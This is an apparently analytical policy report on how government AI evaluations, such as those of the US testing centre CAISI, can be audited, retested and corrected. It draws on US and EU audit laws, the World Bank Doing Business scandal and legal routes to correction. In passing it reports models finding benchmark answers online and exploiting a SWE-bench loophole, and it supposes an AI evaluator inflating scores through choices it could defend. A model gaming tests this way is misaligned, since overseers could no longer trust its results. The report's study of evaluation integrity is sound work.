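The proposed system is also opt-in, so companies that expected bad results could stay out. And because the clearinghouse would be a federal body, an official who controlled assignments could send a favoured company to a lenient auditor. Drawing auditors at random from the qualified list, and publishing both the list and the draw, would largely prevent this favouritism.

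### Audit laws in Illinois and California, and the EU's panel

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Its S.B. 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

California has come close to a similar rule. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to hire any, so a developer could comply by disclosing that outsiders had played little part.

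State laws can't compel a federal testing office to open its files, but audits under those laws could still produce findings that the White House doesn't control, provided that the auditors publish enough detail. Congress may override these laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would suspend, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic co-author, said the draft would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

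The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a formal role. The Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 members, a limit it set in rules adopted in 2025. Members must be independent of AI developers, may not take instructions from anyone about their panel work, and must publish a declaration of interests. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission may appoint panel members to test a model on its behalf.

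These rules protect the experts from direction better than a voluntary agreement would. But the Commission chooses the members and decides whether to act on an alert or forward a request for information. The panel can make it harder for officials to claim that nobody warned them, but it can't force them to investigate.

### Proposals to protect the American centre

Members of Congress want to establish the centre in law, and some have also proposed giving it more money or moving it out of NIST. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House bills, calls it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also supports a statute, though he wants the centre to concentrate on standards.

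Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, passed the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. According to a PolicyRisk summary, the centre could hire up to 15 technical experts and would gain no regulatory powers for five years.

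Transformer expects a statute to help insulate the centre from political influence. It would make the centre harder to abolish, since a later Commerce Secretary couldn't do so without Congress. It would do much less to protect the director from pressure. Under the text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered, the Secretary, acting through an under secretary, appoints the director and must choose someone qualified. A director whom the Secretary can also dismiss still has the same reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

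Legal limits on dismissing officials may not hold up in court. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, citing *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A duty to publish would probably be easier to defend, because it leaves the president free to choose his officials. For example, Congress could require the centre to release each assessment by a deadline or explain in writing why it had not. Under that rule, officials could not have ordered the June 2026 halt without giving reasons that Congress could examine.

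A section of the June draft would move the centre out of NIST, make it a separate part of the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee the organisations that audit developers, according to Transformer. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. A move would probably give the centre more influence, and Energy has its own supercomputers and security expertise. But the centre would leave an agency whose main business is measurement, and it would lose the protections of NIST's integrity directive unless its new parent organisation adopted similar rules. If it stayed within Commerce, it would also still answer to the same Secretary.

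H.R. 9363 wouldn't settle the question. An earlier version of the bill says only that the Secretary "may" study a move, and PolicyRisk also describes the study as optional.

The bill wouldn't guarantee the centre's funding either. It authorises up to $20 million, but Congress must still provide the money each year. Obernolte withdrew his amendment for $100 million because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Even money from outside the yearly budget isn't fully secure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funds from the Federal Reserve, but in 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum it could draw.

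#### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9363 had not become law by late November 2026. None of the AI bills from the Science Committee had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena. In February, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would also establish the centre by law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that an earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024.

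The June draft is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released by Obernolte and Trahan. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Its authors split it into 11 bills because eight committees might have had to consider the whole text. The frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to submit to review by independent verification organisations. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

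The FRONTIER Act would also make government testing more consequential. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Companies and officials would then have much stronger reasons to pressure whoever measured the risk.

Obernolte has suggested combining the pieces for a vote in December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), that House Republicans hope to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER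 Act and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict.

### Industry capture, secrecy and foreign politics

Independent review could simply replace political influence with the industry's, because most people who can test a frontier model have worked with the companies or may want to. The best safeguards are neutral assignment, fixed fees from a common pool and random rechecks, and the Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think they work. Disclosure is weaker, because readers can't tell how much a friendship or a contract changed a finding.

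Secrecy is a harder problem, because a reviewer may need to see a working attack to judge whether a warning was justified. The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. These reviews may be a good way to find dangerous abilities, but the public would probably learn little from them.

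Reviewers with security clearances can deal with much of this problem. Inspectors general, GAO and congressional intelligence committees have staff who can read classified reports. They could tell the public whether a summary was fair and whether officials had a good reason to withhold the rest. CAISI could also publish a list of its finished assessments, with dates and a general reason for each one it holds back. The list would let outsiders check for selective publication, and in most cases it would be of little use to an attacker.

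In October 2026 two senators, one from each party, urged the White House to ensure that federal laboratories, including the Energy Department's, could test models independently. They also wanted qualified private testers to complement the government's work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Federal laboratories have many scientists with security clearances, so they could repeat a test that a university couldn't. But they answer to the same president as CAISI, so their work would protect better against technical mistakes than against White House pressure.

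Foreign institutes are outside the president's control, but they have political interests of their own. Britain, for example, needs American companies to keep giving UK AISI access to their models. A foreign result is most convincing when it goes against the interests of the government that published it. If British and American institutes agree that a Chinese model is weak, their agreement is therefore less persuasive than the same conclusion from a Chinese institute.

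Governments could make political differences easier to detect by agreeing on a test plan in advance, publishing their results separately and exchanging transcripts for a third country to mark. They could do this now for open-weight models, but they would need the companies' consent for unreleased American models.

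## When a later evaluation corrects or invalidates an earlier one

Suppose a government office reports in March that a chatbot refused 95% of requests for help with making a weapon, and an independent laboratory tests the chatbot again in June. The new test can do any of four things to the earlier finding:

- Confirm it: the laboratory runs a comparable test on the same version of the chatbot and also gets about 95%.
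- Correct it: the laboratory gets 60% on the same version and shows that the office had counted answers that timed out as refusals.
- Remove the reason to believe it: the laboratory reads the office's logs and discovers that a broken tool stopped most of the requests from reaching the chatbot. Nobody yet knows the true figure.
- Replace it: the developer updated the chatbot in May, and the laboratory gets 60% on the new version. The old figure may still be right for the old version.

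Of the two 60% results, only the correction shows that the office was wrong, though a newspaper could report either as proof. If the laboratory gets 60% on the same version and can't explain the difference, the question stays open until somebody compares the two tests. Estimates that measure different things, such as the rival figures for DeepSeek V4's lag, don't correct one another.

Earlier evaluations are probably most often replaced, because companies release new models so quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The assessment covered the company's newest model for only four weeks, though it is still useful to anyone who runs GLM-5.2. NIST's list of CAISI updates also has an entry on GLM-5.3 that did not appear on CAISI's main page in November. CAISI therefore seems to have published something on at least one more Chinese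 model after its two July reports, and the gap in its published assessments may be mostly limited to American models.

### Evidence against a finding and evidence against its support

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be true.

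For example, if a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. If the painter says she painted it white, her statement is a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that red lamps are shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater, because the wall would look red whatever its colour. You no longer have a good reason to believe it is red, but you haven't learned that it is white.

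Proof of interference usually weakens the support for a finding without showing that the finding is false. If a minister ordered an office to call a model safe, the office's report is no longer a reason to believe that the model is safe, but the minister may have happened to be right. Treating a compromised report as proof of the opposite conclusion is the same kind of mistake as continuing to trust it.

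A memo the CIA released in July 2025 is an example of criticism that undercuts. It criticised the analysis behind the conclusion that Russia interfered in the 2016 election because it wanted Donald Trump to win. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the memo did not directly contradict any earlier intelligence. If the criticism is sound, readers should be less confident about Russia's motive, but they have no new reason to think that Russia wanted Trump to lose.

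Proof of interference sometimes also shows what the evaluators originally found. If an official edited a report whose earlier draft called the model unsafe, that draft is evidence against the published verdict. The edit itself is only a reason to distrust the published version.

### How far a compromised report should move a reader

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being safe before any test. An honest evaluator calls 90% of safe models "safe", but also mistakenly calls 20% of unsafe models "safe". Of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe, so the evaluator would call 630 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones "safe". A model with a "safe" report therefore has a 630 / 690, or 91%, chance of being safe.

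Now suppose officials dictate a "safe" verdict for half of all models, whatever the evidence, and the evaluator judges the rest honestly. Of the 700 safe models, 350 get a dictated "safe" and 315 get an honest one. Of the 300 unsafe models, 150 get a dictated "safe" and 30 get one by mistake. The chance that a model called "safe" is safe falls to 665 / 845, or 79%. The reader still learns something from the report, because some "safe" verdicts are honest and the reader doesn't know which.

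Later, an independent evaluator with the same honest error rates tests the model and calls it "unsafe". Such an evaluator calls 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones "unsafe". Of the 845 models that the first office called "safe", it would call 144 unsafe ones and about 67 safe ones "unsafe", so the chance that the model is safe drops to 32%. If the reader ignores the first report and starts again from 70%, the second report alone lowers the chance to 23%.

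| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 70% |
| An honest office reported "safe" | 91% |
| An office reported "safe", and officials dictate half of its findings | 79% |
| Officials dictated this "safe" report without regard to the evidence | 70% |
| An honest "safe", then an independent "unsafe" | 57% |
| A "safe" from the office with half its findings dictated, then an independent "unsafe" | 32% |
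| An independent "unsafe" alone | 23% |
| An "unsafe" from the office with half its findings dictated | 23% |

The reader should discard the first report completely only if there is proof that officials dictated it. Without that proof, a general suspicion that officials dictate half of such reports justifies only giving the first one less weight, so 32% is the right figure. The calculation also assumes that the two evaluators err independently. If both used the same faulty benchmark, the second report should change the reader's estimate less.

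In the last row, the compromised office's report goes against the pressure and is therefore as strong evidence as the same report from an honest office. Officials in this example only ever dictate "safe", so an "unsafe" report must come from the half of cases that they left alone. The office would report "unsafe" for 120 of the 300 unsafe models and 35 of the 700 safe ones. Both numbers are half of what an honest office would report, so the chance that a model reported "unsafe" is actually safe is the same, 35 / 155, or 23%.

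If an office's superiors want foreign models to look bad, its favourable findings about those models deserve full weight. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini is an example, assuming officials wanted the opposite result. That assumption can be wrong, since officials can disagree with one another or change their minds. The argument is therefore safer when there is evidence of what they wanted before the test.

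How the officials interfere also affects what a reader should conclude. Suppose they never change a "safe" draft but change half of the "unsafe" drafts to "safe". The office would then publish "safe" reports on the same 665 safe and 180 unsafe models, so a reader who knows about the practice but not which reports officials changed should again put the chance that a model reported as "safe" is safe at 79%. But if someone proves that officials changed a particular report, the reader learns that its draft said "unsafe", and the chance that the model is safe falls to 23% instead of returning to 70%. Investigators should therefore try to recover the draft as well as the order.

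If officials publish every "safe" report and block every "unsafe" one, then the absence of a report after a test is known to have finished means the same as an "unsafe" verdict, and again leaves a 23% chance that the model is safe. This doesn't apply to the halt of June 2026 as Hindustan Times described it, because an instruction to stop all assessments, whether or not their results would be welcome, makes the absence of any one of them uninformative.

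### What a fair retest needs

A retest can correct an earlier finding about a model only if it tests the same weights and, if the finding concerned misuse, the same safeguards. If the first test covered a company's app, with its filters, and the second covered the downloaded weights, the results can differ and both be right.

To correct an earlier evaluation, a later one must also test the same thing. A test of whether a model can find a software flaw doesn't correct a test of whether it can exploit one. Even a small rule change can alter what is being tested. CVE-Bench, for example, tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. CAISI's old instructions restricted models to the information and files it supplied. NIST reports that CAISI found these rules too broad and then let models download and inspect the target software's source code, while still forbidding them to look up exploits.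 A model that scores higher under the new rule may do so only because it could read the code. To compare it with older models, CAISI would have to rerun those under the new rule.

Elicitation should be comparable too. NIST reports that when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it allowed up to a million "weighted tokens", a measure of how much text the model reads and writes, for each of two tests, and up to half a million for a third. A laboratory that allowed ten times as much might get a better score, which would show that CAISI's token limit had held the model back. That would matter to anyone worried about well-funded attackers, but it wouldn't show that CAISI had reported its own test wrongly.

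Evaluators don't always know how their settings differ. CAISI was looking for cheating when it discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, with internet access, and that others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow it, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. It has since decided to run its coding tests fully offline, so its new coding scores may not be directly comparable with its old ones.

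Transcripts make some corrections possible without a new test. The SWE-bench project publishes logs of the runs behind its public ranking. After people discovered that models could exploit a project's version history, outsiders used those logs to see how much the loophole had affected the scores. NIST recommends that evaluators share transcripts where they can, and suggests releasing a representative subset when they need to keep the rest of a test private. Without transcripts, an outsider who gets a different score can seldom tell whether the first office made a mistake or the model behaved differently the second time.

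### Why some findings can never be checked again

Anyone with enough computing power can retest an open-weight model for as long as a copy exists. A laboratory in another country could repeat CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 five years from now. It would need the same questions, software and prompts, which evaluators can preserve.

The developer of a closed model can update or retire it at any time. If the developer deletes the old version, no outsider can repeat the government's test. Preserved transcripts would still let reviewers check how the office scored the answers, but not whether better prompts would have revealed a danger that the office missed. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep a sealed copy of each tested version and let reviewers run it later. Because developers give the American and British offices access voluntarily, those offices would have to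 write this requirement into their testing agreements.

If CAISI was too harsh on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4, anyone can collect evidence of the error, but any evidence that it was too lenient on an unreleased American model may disappear with that model's next update.

A retest can't undo what people have already done because of the first result. If a government clears an open-weight model and a second test finds that it helps people make a biological weapon, the government can withdraw its approval, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A mistaken ban is easier to reverse, but the company may by then have lost customers who won't return. The appropriate precaution depends on which mistake is harder to repair. A second evaluation before the weights are released is worth some delay. A ban based on one urgent test can take effect at once, provided it expires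 by a fixed date unless a second test supports it.

### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Senior Bank officials had data in two editions altered, and the Bank later corrected the record. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. Ronald Machen, a former US attorney, led the investigation with the law firm WilmerHale, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*.

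#### Three changes for China

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital and needed China's support. China had ranked 78th the year before, and its officials repeatedly complained that the ranking ignored their reforms. The new draft put China 85th because countries ranked near it had improved more than it had. On 16 October a manager approved the report with that ranking and authorised sending it to the printer.

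The next day aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the report's team to discuss how to raise China's position. At the aides' request, the team calculated that adding Hong Kong's data to China's would put China in 70th place. On 18 October the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, told the team that it couldn't use Hong Kong's data for political reasons and needed another solution. Someone suggested counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging them, but this would have raised China's competitors too. On 19 October the head of the research department recommended publishing the real numbers with an explanation.

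Instead, a few of the report's managers searched for data that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They found three items, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. On getting credit, they gave China a higher mark for a law on secured loans, although experts disagreed about the law's effect. Together the changes added almost one point to China's score and returned the country to 78th place. The Bank published the report on 31 October.

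An outsider who examined only the decision on the loan law would probably have found it reasonable. It was interference because, as emails and interviews later showed, the managers made it to raise China's ranking, under pressure from the Bank's leaders. An AI evaluator could make similar choices about a doubtful answer, a generous prompt or a borderline benchmark to raise a model's score, and could defend each choice separately.

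#### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan

An August 2019 draft for the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report and by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. The team checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so it raised Saudi Arabia's score instead to put it ahead. One change, to the time companies needed to comply with a new tax, also affected the United Arab Emirates because its tax system was similar, but its overall rank stayed the same. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice at the time, some of it on issues that the report measured.

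Azerbaijan lost almost two points and its place on the same list because Djankov refused to count three of its reforms. He suspected its government of influencing the businesspeople who supplied the data. He overruled the team, which had audited the data and confirmed most of the reforms. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. In his interview he defended leaving out the reforms and said the new method made the report more accurate.

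Azerbaijan's case is harder to judge than China's. Djankov's suspicion could have been correct, and a proper investigation of the contributors might have supported it. But he imposed his own view after the staff's check had contradicted it, so the published score was not good evidence about Azerbaijan's reforms, whoever was right.

#### Two kinds of inquiry

Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the China ranking appeared. Many had been afraid of Djankov, and they approached the department's managers only after he had left. The Bank then paused the next edition. The World Bank lists four reviews: a management review of the altered data, a wider check of the reports from 2016 to 2020, an internal audit of how staff produced the report, and an outside panel's review of its method. It also published a corrected version of the complete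 historical data. Undoing the three changes returns China to 85th place for 2018.

Machen and colleagues at WilmerHale investigated who had caused the changes to the data. They did not check whether the data were accurate, because the Bank's reviewers had already done so. They collected about five million documents, read the 80,000 most likely to matter and interviewed more than three dozen people. Their findings undermine trust in the process that produced the rankings. From those findings alone, readers would have known that China's ranking of 78th was unreliable, but they needed the data review to know what should replace it.

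The Bank could make the correction without settling who was responsible, which people still dispute. Investigators found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes, but thought his aides were probably doing what they believed he wanted. They concluded that Georgieva had pressured staff and brought in Djankov, then her adviser, to help. She and Djankov denied this. Djankov said he was in London for most of the period, but emails and building records made the investigators doubt him. Some evidence was gone because the Bank wipes employees' phones when they leave or change devices.

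By 2021 Georgieva was head of the IMF. In an IMF statement quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, she said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter that October and kept her in the job.

The Bank ended the series in September 2021. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* (2021) reports that the Bank referred to complaints about ethical matters involving current and former staff. The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and scores countries on several measures but gives no overall rank. Officials can no longer fight over a single rank, though a country can still press for a better score on any measure.

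Several of WilmerHale's recommendations would also suit an AI testing office. They include written rules for changing data late in the process, regular outside audits, and giving researchers the underlying data after publication. Staff believed that Djankov's late change of method broke the Bank's policy, but none could produce a written rule against it. A written rule would have given them a safer way to object, and investigators would have had less need to work out his motives.

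### Corrections of AI evaluations

No government is known to have formally corrected or withdrawn a published evaluation of an AI model. None of the entries on NIST's list of updates in late November 2026 appears to announce a correction or withdrawal. But the list might not show a quiet change to an existing page, and other governments publish only part of their work, so some corrections may have gone largely unnoticed.

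CAISI came closest to correcting an earlier evaluation when it searched its old records and disclosed that two OpenAI models had found some Cybench answers online. It deserves credit for the disclosure because the error had helped American models. But the DeepSeek report also included Cybench results, and the list has no entry for a revised edition, so someone who reads only that report may never learn about the problem.

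Web pages can also change without an explanation. CAISI's results page for Kimi K2 Thinking is marked "Updated January 9, 2026", four weeks after the page was published, with no description of what changed. Other NIST pages have similar notes, and the change may have been as small as a corrected spelling mistake. A useful correction notice would include a link to the old version, what changed and why, and any conclusion that no longer holds. The testing office should also tell the agencies that used the result, because a procurement officer is unlikely to check the page again.

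A formal withdrawal isn't automatically more trustworthy than the original. In February 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products, which the agency said had failed its standards for analysis and political independence. Lyngaas reports that President Trump's Intelligence Advisory Board selected them after examining hundreds of products from the past decade. A review led by the CIA's deputy director reached the same conclusion. The agency published three of the products, which came from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations and dealt with LGBT activists, women in violent white extremism, and contraception during the pandemic.

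The reports may well have been poor. The Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had complained for years that such reports contained no intelligence. But a board of the president's advisers chose which old reports to re-examine, and officials serving the same president made the final decision. If the board looked mainly for work on subjects the administration disliked, the selection could be biased even if every report it read was held to a fair standard. Publishing three of the reports helps because readers can judge those. To judge the selection, readers would also need to know how the board chose the reports it examined and which ones passed.

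An AI testing office should follow the same rules when it corrects a report as when it writes one. If a new administration reopens only the unfavourable evaluations of a company it likes, the corrections may be misleading as a group even if each one is accurate. The office could avoid this by re-examining a random sample of old evaluations, or every evaluation that used a faulty benchmark.

### Legal ways to obtain a correction

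The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed as part of a spending law in 2000, lets people in the United States ask federal agencies to correct what they publish. NIST's guidelines under the Act require its information to be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and let "affected persons" ask for corrections. A company that CAISI described unfairly would seem to be affected, and an American business that hosts the company's model might be too.

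The guidelines also set a standard of reproducibility, under which an independent analyst who applies the same methods to the original data should get similar results, within an acceptable margin. The margin should be smaller for more important information. This standard would suit a dispute about an AI evaluation well, but outsiders can't apply the methods to private questions and unpublished transcripts.

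The exclusions are a bigger obstacle. NIST's guidelines do not cover press releases, so a request could not correct Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement that American AI "dominates". They also exclude technical publications, findings and reports that NIST employees publish. NIST could argue that this exclusion covers CAISI's evaluations. A company could reasonably reply that the evaluations are a government centre's official conclusions, which its department uses to support policy, rather than the work of individual scientists. However, NIST would be the first to decide.

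NIST (2019) has committed to answering a correction request within 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer. If NIST refuses the request, the requester can ask it to reconsider. A model may have a successor by the time the first answer arrives. OMB, the White House budget office, explains in *Information Quality Act of 2000*, its summary of 20 years of requests, that the process is for challenging the technical information behind a policy, not for debating the policy. OMB also oversees how agencies apply the Act. If the White House had caused the error, a company using this process would be relying on another White House office to supervise it.

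Courts have offered little help to people whose requests fail. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt producers' group and the US Chamber of Commerce claimed that the Act gave them a right to accurate information from the Department of Health and Human Services. Judge Luttig, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because the Act "does not create any legal right to information or its correctness".

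A company usually has a better chance if it challenges a decision based on the evaluation rather than the evaluation itself. Prime Time, a manufacturer of small cigars, tried both when it disputed payments the Department of Agriculture had demanded. A trial court ruled against it on every claim. The D.C. Circuit (2010) upheld the dismissal of its Information Quality Act claim but revived part of its case about the payments.

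Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, for example because the agency ignored important evidence or gave reasons that its evidence didn't support. The court may instead send the decision back for a better explanation, sometimes leaving it in force in the meantime. The court doesn't calculate a new benchmark score or decide whether a model is safe. After running a better test, the agency can lawfully make the same decision again.

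A later evaluation may be less useful in a court challenge than one would expect, because courts normally judge a decision on the record that the agency had when it made it. A company with a new test often has to ask the agency to reconsider first. Evidence of bad faith can persuade a court to look beyond that record. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the Commerce Secretary's decision to ask about citizenship in the census, which he had said would give the Justice Department data it needed to enforce voting rights. The Court found that this was not his real reason and returned the matter to the Commerce Department, and the administration soon dropped the question.

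That case concerned the department that now runs the AI testing centre, but a company under an export ban could not simply bring the same kind of challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary review under the 1946 law. A developer in Anthropic's position in June 2026 could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would find it much harder to win by showing that the department had relied on a bad test.
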